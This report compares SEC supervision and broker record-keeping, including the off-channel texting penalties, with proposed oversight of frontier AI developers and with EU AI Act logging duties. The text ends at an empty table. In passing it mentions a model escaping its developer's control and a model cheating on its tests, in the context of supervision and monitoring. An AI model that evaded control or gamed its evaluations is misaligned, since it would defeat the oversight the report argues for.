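# Securities regulation as a model for supervising advanced AI: records, logs, reports and examinations

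## How securities firms are supervised, and why the model is proposed for AI

Securities regulation governs how people issue and trade stocks, bonds and other investments. In the United States the main authority is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that Congress created in 1934. According to the SEC Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the SEC oversees capital markets worth $120 trillion and about 40,000 entities, including 15,900 investment advisers, 7,400 companies that report to the public and 3,200 broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves.

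Several researchers have looked to financial regulation as a model for governing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials sometimes find out what is going on inside a brokerage firm, even though the firm knows far more about its business than they do and sometimes has good reasons to hide what it knows. Whether they could do the same at an AI company depends a good deal on how they do it at a brokerage.

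### A year at a brokerage firm

The supervision of a securities firm runs in a cycle: registration, required records, regular reports, examination, correction and, if all that fails, sanction. Before its first trade, a brokerage firm with retail customers must register with the SEC on a form that covers its owners, its lines of business and any disciplinary history. It must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's oversight. The later steps depend on registration, because the SEC can close a firm by taking its registration away.

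Once registered, the firm must keep records and file reports whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. Every working day it records orders, trades and what each customer owns and owes. It keeps these records and its staff's business messages for fixed periods, in a form that examiners can use. It regularly files a financial report that shows officials whether it still has enough liquid capital to repay its customers, and once a year it also files accounts audited by an outside accountant.

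The firm may then be examined, which means that its records, systems and staff are inspected without any prior accusation. The SEC's brochure for firms under examination, *Examination Information for Broker-Dealers, Transfer Agents, Clearing Agencies, Investment Advisers* (2007), cites the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and two 1940 statutes as the basis for this power. Many firms are not examined in a given year. Examiners inspected 53% of broker-dealers in fiscal 2025, and the SEC expects the share to be 45% in both 2026 and 2027. These figures come from the agency's 2027 budget request, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026). They include inspections by bodies like FINRA, so the SEC's own share must be lower, but the budget doesn't show by how much. Investment advisers are examined even less often, with 13% inspected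 in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 11% in 2027.

Officials choose which firms to examine mostly by risk. Orrick's *SEC's Division of Examinations provides guidance on broker-dealer examination process* (2024) lists the factors the agency has made public, including a firm's examination history, tips and complaints, the time since the last visit, and the kinds of customers and products it has. For example, a firm is more likely to be examined if it has been selling complicated products to retirees and two of them have complained. A presentation by the SEC (2013) also lists random examinations, "sweeps" that target a particular risk, and surprise visits.

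Before calling a firm, examiners research it and draw up a risk profile. They use the call to refine the profile and decide what to look at, then send a letter listing the documents to hand over. They read these at the firm's offices or their own, and interview staff. A routine examination covers financial, operational and sales-practice compliance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. For fiscal 2027 the SEC (2026) has told broker-dealers to expect particular attention to their finances, trading practices, supervision of staff, and controls against money laundering. The list also includes "super intelligence", which is the name an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to use for AI, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). Securities examiners therefore already have AI on their agenda, but only as something the firms they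 oversee might use.

Near the end of an examination, the examiners hold an exit conference with the firm. If they have found failings, they describe them in a deficiency letter, and the firm responds with what it will change. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) describes these stages, drawing on the examination handbook that the SEC published on October 1, 2026. In the handbook, the SEC tells its staff to bring "an accessible and collaborative mindset, not an adversarial one." Although the regime relies on records, the staff do not record or transcribe their meetings with firms, and they do not consent to firms doing so by any means, including AI note-takers.

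An SEC alert of June 2026, which Bureaucracy Times quotes, describes advisers who repaid clients after examiners found fee errors. Examiners can refer more serious cases to the SEC's enforcement lawyers, who can seek fines, bar people from the industry or have the firm's registration revoked.

### Two regimes under one name

"The SEC model" can mean supervision, as with our brokerage firm, or disclosure. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information that the public never sees, and who have some freedom in how they act on it. Disclosure means giving information to the public. A carmaker that sells shares to the public, for example, must publish regular reports on its finances and risks, and the SEC can punish it for lying in them. But the SEC doesn't send an examiner every year or two to read the carmaker's emails, and it takes no view on whether the company's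 cars or shares are any good. Investors are supposed to judge that from the published reports.

The distinction between disclosure and supervision matters for AI because a call for "an SEC for AI" could mean either. A developer that publishes its safety policy has made a disclosure, while one that must let officials read its unpublished test results is under supervision. Disclosure does little good if readers cannot judge what they read. Supervision can go wrong if officials miss something or go easy on a firm they have come to like.

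Bank supervision is much closer than securities supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, working only on that company. Large banks send in reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors meet regularly with everyone from the board down and might ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision. Bank supervisors can also act on a concern, whereas a securities examiner spends most of an examination checking a firm against rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, grades each one from 1 (healthy) to 5 (troubled), and a poor grade can lead to the removal of the bank's officers.

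### The argument for supervising AI developers

The best-developed argument for supervision is Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It defines supervision by two elements, strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. The information must include non-public material, which officials can get without a formal investigation by reading internal documents, interviewing employees and sitting in on meetings. Discretion lets them respond with anything from a private warning to a delayed product launch. Wills takes both elements from the history of bank supervision. Our brokerage firm's examiners have the full information powers but rather less discretion, so evidence that bank supervision works only partly supports the securities version.

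In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should grant such powers only when three conditions are met: no other approach to regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills holds that supervising companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions. Fixed rules would go out of date quickly, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so Wills concludes that the government should watch, learn and keep the ability to step in.

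A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then file regular reports, and supervisors would ask for more detail where something looked worrying. At first the supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. Later they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company uses internally, which public reporting requirements would not reliably reveal.

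Wills lists serious drawbacks. Officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary, and firms may not know how to comply. Officials can also come to defer to the industry, especially when it pays far better than the government. And a supervisor that holds several AI companies' secrets would attract hackers. Wills answers that good design and good hiring can contain these problems. That may be right, but it is a claim about how institutions behave over decades, and the third condition (that supervision could achieve its goal) depends on it. The history of financial regulation is one of the few sources of evidence on this question.

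Other writers have proposed parts of the cycle. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) calls for registration and reporting requirements for frontier developers, and a process for setting safety standards. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registers for frontier models and autonomous AI agents, arguing that governments need the legal infrastructure for making rules as well as the rules themselves. A plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes closest to the whole cycle. Developers would undergo government examination and face penalties for noncompliance. They would also file disclosures, every quarter and after any material change, on how far they have automated their own AI research. Some 2026 proposals would give part of the work to a private body like FINRA, and others would put examiners inside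 the companies.

Securities law also offers an answer to the question of what to regulate. The SEC registers the brokerage, so it does not need a new definition every time the brokerage invents a product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI law should likewise cover large developers as companies, as the law does in finance and insurance, instead of covering particular models. Its main evidence is a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which gained much of their ability from "thinking" for longer before they answered. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training would almost certainly have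 used too little computing to meet the bill's threshold. A trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research would not have missed it.

### A search for precedents

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, scored and ranked US federal agencies on five measures that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. They were trying to improve on most comparisons between AI and other industries, which start from a hunch about which industry is similar. The SEC scored very well on these measures.

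| Measure | What the researchers counted | SEC's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Intensiveness | Terms in an agency's regulations that imply a restriction | 96 |
| Expertise | Share of employees with a doctorate or higher | 73 |
| Enforcement | Size and number of fines on current S&P 500 companies since 2000 | 100 |
| Risk assessment | Terms about assessing risk in the regulations | 97 |
| Uncertainty assessment | Terms about assessing uncertainty in the regulations | 100 |
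| Overall | All five combined | 99 |

The enforcement score is the best supported. The researchers found 118 SEC fines of more than $30 million against companies now in the S&P 500, more than twice as many as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had imposed. The SEC is weaker on expertise. About 3% of its employees held a doctorate, compared with 19% at the Federal Reserve. Having a doctorate is a crude measure of the ability to read a broker's books, but probably a better measure of the ability to follow an argument about how a neural network behaves.

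Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted to find cases worth studying, and they warn that their results are neither endorsements of any agency's approach for AI nor definitive rankings. The warning is justified, since three of the five measures rely on word counts, and the same method put a regulation on the use of locomotive horns among the top results. Finance also did less well in their interviews with five experts than in the quantitative results. The experts mentioned the EPA on every measure, but no single financial regulator on more than one.

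Two further problems matter for AI in particular. First, the researchers had planned a sixth measure, of how far an agency focuses on unlikely but catastrophic events, but dropped it because they could not get valid data. Many people who worry about advanced AI care most about that measure. Second, the scores are for the SEC as a whole. Its fines and regulations cover public companies' disclosures as well as the supervision of brokers, so nobody can tell from a rank of 99 which of the two regimes to copy.

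### Five questions for each case

A better way to judge the precedent is to ask the same questions of each part of the regime, starting with whether the records capture what matters. A broker's records come close, because what a customer owns is largely determined by ledger entries. An AI developer's logs and test results are only evidence of how a poorly understood model will behave. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that officials should ask for whatever the company's safety team relies on or ought to rely on, such as logs of a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes out as it works. However, officials cannot obtain results from a test that the company ought to have run but did not.

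An examiner who doubts a broker's ledger can check it against independent records, because every trade has another party, and banks and clearing houses keep their own books on the broker's cash and securities. With AI, one company holds most of the evidence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that supervisors would depend heavily on what the company collects and selects for them, and argues that every other kind of regulation has the same problem in a worse form. That may be true, but supervisors would still lack an independent record to check against. The closest available substitute is for officials to repeat safety tests that gave surprising results, which would require access to the model.

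AI developers have no agreed measure of risk. Banks use Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period at a given level of probability, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage. The lack of an equivalent for AI is a reason to prefer flexible supervision over fixed rules, as the LessWrong essay argues. But it also makes supervisors harder to hold to account, because neither the company nor the public can easily tell a sound judgment from an arbitrary or lenient one.

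It also matters whether harm develops slowly enough for examiners to act. If examiners reach 45% of brokers a year, the average gap between inspections is a little over two years, and longer for firms that look safe. That gap is tolerable when the typical finding is an overcharge that the firm can refund, but it would be much less so for an AI company whose model has been stolen or has escaped its control. According to the essay, the most serious risks will probably arise while companies use their newest models internally for AI research, between product releases, and probably nothing short of continuous monitoring would catch them.

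Finally, close supervision looks much easier in AI than in securities because there are far fewer firms. The SEC asked for 952 full-time examination posts for fiscal 2027 to cover more than 34,000 registrants, or about one post for every 36. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and the LessWrong essay counts three to six. Giving each of ten companies a team as large as those the Federal Reserve gave its biggest banks would take 150 to 200 people. The number of companies may grow, though, because capabilities that only a few can afford today tend to get cheaper. A regulator might then have to limit close supervision to the largest companies and supervise the rest more lightly.

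## Broker-dealer record-keeping rules and the off-channel messaging cases

Examiners depend on a firm's records, so the SEC specifies in some detail what broker-dealers must record. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form it must keep them. Both rules are much older than email. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties because employees had been doing business by text message on their own phones. It imposed them largely under one clause of Rule 17a-4 and the equivalent provision for investment advisers. Anyone drafting a similar rule for frontier AI developers can learn from both the rules and the dispute over those penalties.

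### The records a broker must make

eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online text of Rule 17a-3, lists more than thirty items. The most basic is the blotter, a daily list of every purchase and sale and every movement of cash or securities, with the price, the account and the other party to the trade. The firm must also keep ledgers that arrange the same events by customer and by security. An examiner can therefore start from one trade in the blotter, find it in the customer's account, and look up where the firm is supposed to be holding the shares.

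For every order, even one the firm never carries out, it must write a memorandum recording the terms, any later changes, when the order arrived, when the firm sent it on, and the employee responsible for the account. If the rule covered only completed trades, a broker could hold back a customer's order to sell while selling the firm's own shares, and the records would show nothing unusual.

The firm must also keep each employee's work history for the past ten years, any disciplinary record, a list of the trades the employee was paid for, and a file of written complaints against the employee, including how the firm dealt with them. Larger firms must document how they control their financial risks. Most firms must calculate their liquid capital, which the rules call net capital, at least once a month.

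Suppose a retired teacher complains that her broker put most of her savings into a speculative mining stock. An examiner can look up the income, net worth and investment goals in her account record, the time of the order, whether the broker placed it at his own discretion, what he earned from it, and whether other customers have complained about him. If he cheated her, no single record would show it, but he would have had to falsify several of them consistently to hide it.

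The rule also requires each office to keep a list of the people who can explain its records without delay, so an examiner who cannot follow a ledger knows whom to ask. This modest requirement would be useful in AI.

### How long and in what form

Rule 17a-4 sets the retention periods, and its full text is in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Firms must keep most records for at least six years or at least three, and in both cases the records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

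| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Blotters, ledgers, customer accounts and securities positions | 6 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Order memoranda, trade confirmations and complaints | 3 years |
| Business communications, including internal ones | 3 years |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
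| Articles of incorporation and minutes | Life of the firm |

When an SEC representative asks for a record, the firm must promptly provide a copy that is "legible, true, complete, and current". The standard is stricter for electronic records, which the firm must be ready to produce immediately.

Until 2022, a firm that kept its records electronically had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC then gave firms the option of using a system that allows changes, provided that it keeps an audit trail of every modification and deletion, with the time, the person responsible where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original. Suppose a trader wants to change the time on an order memorandum from 2:15 to 1:45, so that it comes before a jump in the price. The older format would prevent this, while the newer system would let him do it but keep a record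 from which an examiner could see both times, his name and when he made the change.

Unalterable storage prevents tampering, but it usually means a separate archive that staff never work in. An audit trail makes tampering visible and can sit inside the systems that people use every day, which is more convenient, but it is only as trustworthy as the controls on whoever administers the system. The rule also guards against uncooperative firms. A senior executive or an unaffiliated outside party must sign a promise to supply the records if the firm fails to do so. A cloud company that stores the records must promise not to obstruct the SEC's access, and a brokerage that leaves the business must keep its records until the retention periods end.

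None of this helps with a record that never entered the system.

### Why a missing record is an offence in itself

A firm breaks the rules if it doesn't make or keep a required record. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone committed fraud, that a customer lost money, or that the missing record contained anything important. Without such a rule, a firm that expected trouble might do better to destroy a damaging document than to hand it over, because examiners would have to prove what it said, which is often impossible. Enron's auditor, for example, destroyed audit papers in 2001.

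This also makes the examiner's job more manageable. An examiner can check in an afternoon whether a firm has its order memoranda for last March, while finding out whether a broker misled a customer can take years because it depends on what the broker said and intended. If the firm can't produce the memoranda, the examiner has a reason to look more closely at that month.

The law treats failing to keep messages differently from using them to commit fraud, as a recent case shows. The SEC accused representatives of the brokerage Arete Wealth Management of recommending an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and of using text messages to hide what they were doing. In February 2026, the judge dismissed the theory that two representatives had committed securities fraud by hiding their conduct in text messages, but allowed the SEC to proceed against the firm for failing to keep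 the messages and against the two representatives for aiding that failure (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). The SEC still had to prove the charges that survived.

Arete had argued that the rule was too vague to enforce. The clause on communications covers messages that relate to a firm's "business as such", a phrase the rule has used since 1961 without defining it, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The SEC explained in 2001 that whether a firm must keep a message depends on the message's content and audience, not on whether it is on paper or electronic. The judge had little difficulty applying the phrase because the texts were about soliciting customers and raising money. Messages about a client dinner, or a colleague's mood after a bad trading day, might have been harder to classify.

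### The off-channel cases

"Off-channel" is the industry's term for business messages sent through an app or account that the firm has not approved and does not archive. The SEC's campaign against them began with J.P. Morgan Securities, the brokerage arm of JPMorgan Chase. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had preserved none of these messages. Employees did this openly within the firm, and so did managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policy.

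During the same period, SEC staff sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous investigations. The firm frequently responded without searching its employees' phones. It acknowledged that, as a result, the SEC had received some evidence late and had lost some permanently. The firm agreed to pay $125 million, accepted a censure and hired a compliance consultant. On the same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, announced a $75 million penalty for related failures at JPMorgan (CFTC, 2021).

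Examiners could not have found these messages by reading the firm's archive. They would have had to notice that messages were missing, perhaps from an archived email in which somebody suggested moving a conversation to WhatsApp. This is a weakness in a system built on records, and the off-channel messaging continued for almost three years even though many people at the firm knew about it.

The SEC then opened investigations at other firms and announced settlements in rounds. Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings, but here it generally obtained admissions. In the 2023 round, for example, the SEC reported that the broker-dealers had admitted to off-channel messaging since at least 2019. It imposed smaller penalties on firms that reported themselves. In that round, three related companies in the Perella Weinberg group did so and together paid $2.5 million,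 while Nuveen Securities paid $8.5 million.

In an April 2026 release, the SEC reported 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The number of firms is probably somewhat higher than 95, because one action could cover several related companies. The derivatives regulator had imposed another $1.1 billion in more than 20 actions by September 2024.

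The SEC announced its last big group of settlements in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million. According to Choe and Patrone, it had brought no similar cases by March 2026. In its April 2026 release, the SEC, under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, said the cases "identified no direct investor harm", rested on a misreading of the law and wasted the agency's resources.

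Even so, the SEC has not excused every firm. It refused a request from 16 firms to soften their settlements, as Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications* describes. It also kept the record-keeping charge against Arete when it amended its complaint in April 2025, though it could easily have dropped the charge. FINRA fined another firm $750,000 for off-channel messages in January 2026.

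The SEC may change the rule next. Its July 2026 regulatory agenda includes amendments to the record-keeping rules for brokers and advisers, both labelled "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had scheduled the two proposals for October, and that the one for brokers would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". The SEC does not appear to have issued either proposal by early December, and the existing rules still apply.

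### Were the penalties justified?

Defenders argue mainly that off-channel messaging obstructs investigations. When the SEC announced the JPMorgan settlement, its deputy director of enforcement, Sanjay Wadhwa, said that the firm's record-keeping failures had hindered several investigations. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, pointed to the foreign exchange scandal of 2013, in which traders had used unofficial channels to break the law. Requiring firms to keep emails would achieve very little if they could avoid scrutiny by moving awkward conversations to WhatsApp.

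The critics' first complaint is that the penalties were out of proportion. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's main trade association, argued in a letter to the SEC that the cases had generally revealed no violations other than breaches of the retention rules. The 16 firms that asked for softer terms complained that the SEC had treated them more harshly than firms it caught later. The SEC refused their request, but Hester Peirce, a commissioner who dissented, questioned whether the settlements were fair.

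The other complaint is that no firm could have complied. The best example is Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. According to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024), the bank also had a record of disciplining employees who broke its messaging policy. The SEC still found a violation because the bank's monitoring had not ensured that staff followed the policy every time. The SEC did not explain what more the bank should have done. Peirce and fellow commissioner Mark Uyeda dissented, writing that "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance."

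Mersinger (2024), a commissioner at the derivatives regulator, feared in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler* that one of the agency's cases would suggest that "everything is a business record". Choe and Patrone report a similar worry among industry observers. People now text where they once talked in the hallway, so a rule written for letters and memos now covers conversations that nobody used to record.

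The argument that there was no harm is weaker than the SEC now suggests. Investigators can't tell whether a message they can't read would have exposed a fraud, so the violation itself is part of the reason no harm has been proven. JPMorgan admitted that evidence was permanently lost, which makes it hard to argue that nothing was at stake. Still, the missing messages may well have been mostly harmless, and lost evidence in one firm's case does not justify the size of 95 penalties.

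The complaint about impossible standards is stronger. Qatalyst is an imperfect example, since the SEC found that its senior leaders were among those sending the messages, and that this went on after the first cases in 2021. But the SEC imposed no penalty, because Qatalyst had reported itself and fixed the problem. An agency can treat every missing record as a violation and still reserve large penalties for firms whose managers ignored the rule. The SEC did some of this, but its orders did not make clear how much effort would be enough.

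It is hard to tell whether these cases changed anyone's behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reported that firms had put more effort into compliance, and some firms reported their own violations, which suggests that they had at least started looking. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean fewer missing messages, and Qatalyst's senior staff kept messaging off-channel after JPMorgan's penalty had been widely reported. A reliable measure would need a count of the messages that firms failed to capture, which the firms don't have.

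AI is creating new kinds of records for the rule to cover. Firms now have to decide whether to keep automatic meeting transcripts and AI agents' messages to customers. According to Choe and Patrone, the SEC's director of investment management has acknowledged that AI-generated records have worsened the confusion over what to keep.

### A books-and-records list for frontier developers

A comparable rule for AI would start with a list of documents that developers must create even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing. Most of the important documents have a fairly close counterpart in a brokerage's records.

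| Broker's record | Developer's counterpart | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Blotter of trades | Register of large training runs, with dates, computing power, main data sources, changes of objective and who approved them | Whether the company has trained a model it has not reported |
| Order memoranda, including unexecuted orders | Every safety evaluation, including ones that staff abandoned or repeated | Whether the company published only its best results |
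| Approvals by a responsible manager | Safety sign-off for each release or internal use, with the evidence, conditions and any objections | Who knew what when the company went ahead |
| Complaints file | Safety concerns from staff and users, with the company's response | Whether the company ignored a warning |
| Business communications | Internal messages about known risks | Whether the formal records match what people were saying |

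The second row is important. Suppose a company tests a model's ability to help with a cyberattack five times, with slightly different instructions, and gets one alarming result. If the company has to keep only the result it relied on, it can discard the alarming one without lying. A rule modeled on the order memorandum would prevent this by requiring the company to start recording when the test begins.

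Rule 17a-3 also suggests a partial solution to the problem that officials can't read the results of a test a company never ran. A brokerage that must keep a monthly record of its net capital has to calculate it every month. A rule could likewise require a dated evaluation record for each new model, so that skipping the test would itself be a violation. But while the SEC wrote the formula for net capital, there is no agreed formula for whether a model is dangerous, so a company could satisfy the rule with a weak test. Officials would have to specify some tests and keep updating them, or require the company to explain in writing why it thought its own tests were good enough.

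An evaluation score also depends on the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it could use and how long it could work, so the score means little without a record of those conditions. Rule 17a-4 addresses a similar problem on a smaller scale. It lets a brokerage regenerate certain reports on unusual account activity on request instead of storing them. If the brokerage has changed its computer system, it must explain the changes that affected the report, or supply the settings it used if it can no longer reproduce the report at all. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to save the test settings, the raw outputs and the model itself, so that officials could ask for the test to be run again. Thieves would want the saved models, so it would be safer to keep them on the developer's own secured systems and let examiners run tests there.

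A developer could keep its training, evaluation and sign-off records until some years after it withdraws the model, much as a broker-dealer must keep a compliance manual until three years after it stops using it. Counting three years from the date of each record would work poorly, because a model may stay in use for years and a problem may only come to light near the end. The routine logs that a deployed system generates are far bulkier and would probably need a shorter period.

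Internal messages would be the hardest item, and the off-channel cases mostly show the danger of poor drafting. A duty to keep messages about "AI safety" would be about as vague as the broker-dealer rule's "business as such". It would be easier to name the people covered, such as those who train, test or approve models, and require the company to archive everything they send on approved work channels. Software can do that without judging each message. The law could then treat an occasional off-channel text as a minor breach and reserve serious penalties for companies whose leaders tolerate such messages or use them to hide something. Qatalyst never learned what monitoring would have counted as reasonable, so the law should also define that.

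Such an archive could still make people more careful about what they write. A researcher who suspects that a model is cheating on its tests may mention it over lunch rather than in a message that a regulator could read. Brokers also have reason to keep things out of writing, but a safety team depends more on people raising doubts before they can prove them. Requiring a space for objections in the sign-off record would help a little, because at least one document would then have to show whether anyone disagreed.

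## Logging duties for AI systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires record-keeping for AI, although most of the duties have yet to take effect. The Act places many of its demands on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and identifying faces from a distance. Annex I covers AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system.

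### What the Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

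The provider has to work out which events those are, whereas the broker-dealer rule lists each record a firm must keep. For a tool that ranks job applicants, one provider might log every score, the model version that produced it and each time a recruiter overruled it. Another might log much less and argue that this was enough for the tool's purpose.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. If police use face recognition to look for a suspect at a railway station, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the image that led to a match, and who verified the result. An inspector could then check whether anyone had reviewed the match before officers stopped the person. The log doesn't have to include faces that produced no match, which protects passers-by but makes it hard to find out how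 many suspects the system missed.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Each duty covers only the logs under that company's control. If a bank runs a credit-scoring system on its own servers and sends nothing back to the developer, only the bank must keep the logs. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

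Providers must keep technical documentation much longer than logs. Under Article 18, they must keep it available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. It covers the system's design, data, risk management and test reports, which the responsible staff must date and sign. A system that stays in use for twelve years could therefore outlast the duty to keep its documentation.

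| Duty | Who owes it | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | Lifetime of the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
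| Document a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Model developer | 10 years under the code of practice | August 2025 |

### The postponement and the missing standard

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the amending law came into force on July 27, 2026. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into Annex I products. Until those dates, running a high-risk system without logs does not breach the AI Act, though other laws may require some of the same records.

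According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. Once the Commission has formally cited a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. Because Article 12 is so general, engineers will probably look to the standard to learn what a log should contain.

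Two standards are in draft, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, along with a model for organizing the information. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished, with the international draft at its final stage and the European one out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 14, 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to implement it.

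### What general-purpose models owe instead

Article 12's logging duties apply to AI systems with particular uses. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers under that chapter since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that July's amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

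The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models requires developers to document their models, but not to log what the models do in use. A developer must describe how it trained and tested the model and give this description to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties. For example, if a recruitment company builds a high-risk screening tool on a general-purpose model, the company must make sure the tool keeps logs, while the model's developer supplies documentation.

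The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. Signatories fill in a standard form covering matters such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. They update the form when the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

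The code requires more of developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, their safety evaluations and the results, and their safeguards. They must also record the main decisions they made in assessing and reducing risk. These records are fairly close to the evaluation and sign-off records in the books-and-records list for frontier developers, but a description of evaluations can leave out an abandoned test.

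There is a large gap between the two sets of duties. A general-purpose model can work as an agent, using software tools to take actions such as sending emails, editing code and spending money. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to log these actions unless someone puts the model to a high-risk use.

### One log entry, and what it costs to keep

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A useful log entry for one payment might look like this.

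| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | October 14, 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Model version | Payments agent 3.1, on a model released on September 2 |
| Instruction | Finance manager: pay this week's invoices |
| Document used | Invoice 2210 from a timber supplier, for €4,200 |
| Tool call | Request to the bank to send €4,200 to the account ending 8831 |
| Approval | Finance manager, at 10:41:50 |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment, with its reference number |

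Now suppose that the invoice was forged and the account belonged to a thief. An investigator could see that the instruction was genuine, that the agent took the account number from the invoice, and that the manager approved the payment. With the model version and the saved invoice, the investigator could also rerun the agent to see whether it misses the forgery again. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends also using identifiers that link a model to the training run and datasets that produced it.

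The entry doesn't show whether the manager checked the account number or just clicked "approve". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is a general weakness of AI logs, which typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from confusion over whether a person or the system was supposed to check something. The furniture maker could narrow the gap by logging when the request appeared on the manager's screen and what it displayed, because an approval given after one second with the account number hidden involved little checking.

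Storage is cheap for a company like this one. If the entry takes up 2 kilobytes, about a page of text, a much larger company making 10,000 such payments a day would store 20 megabytes a day. A full trace, including every document the agent read and everything it wrote, might take 200 kilobytes per payment. By comparison, a model developer's systems might carry out a billion tasks of this size a day.

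| What the company keeps | Per day | 6 months | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
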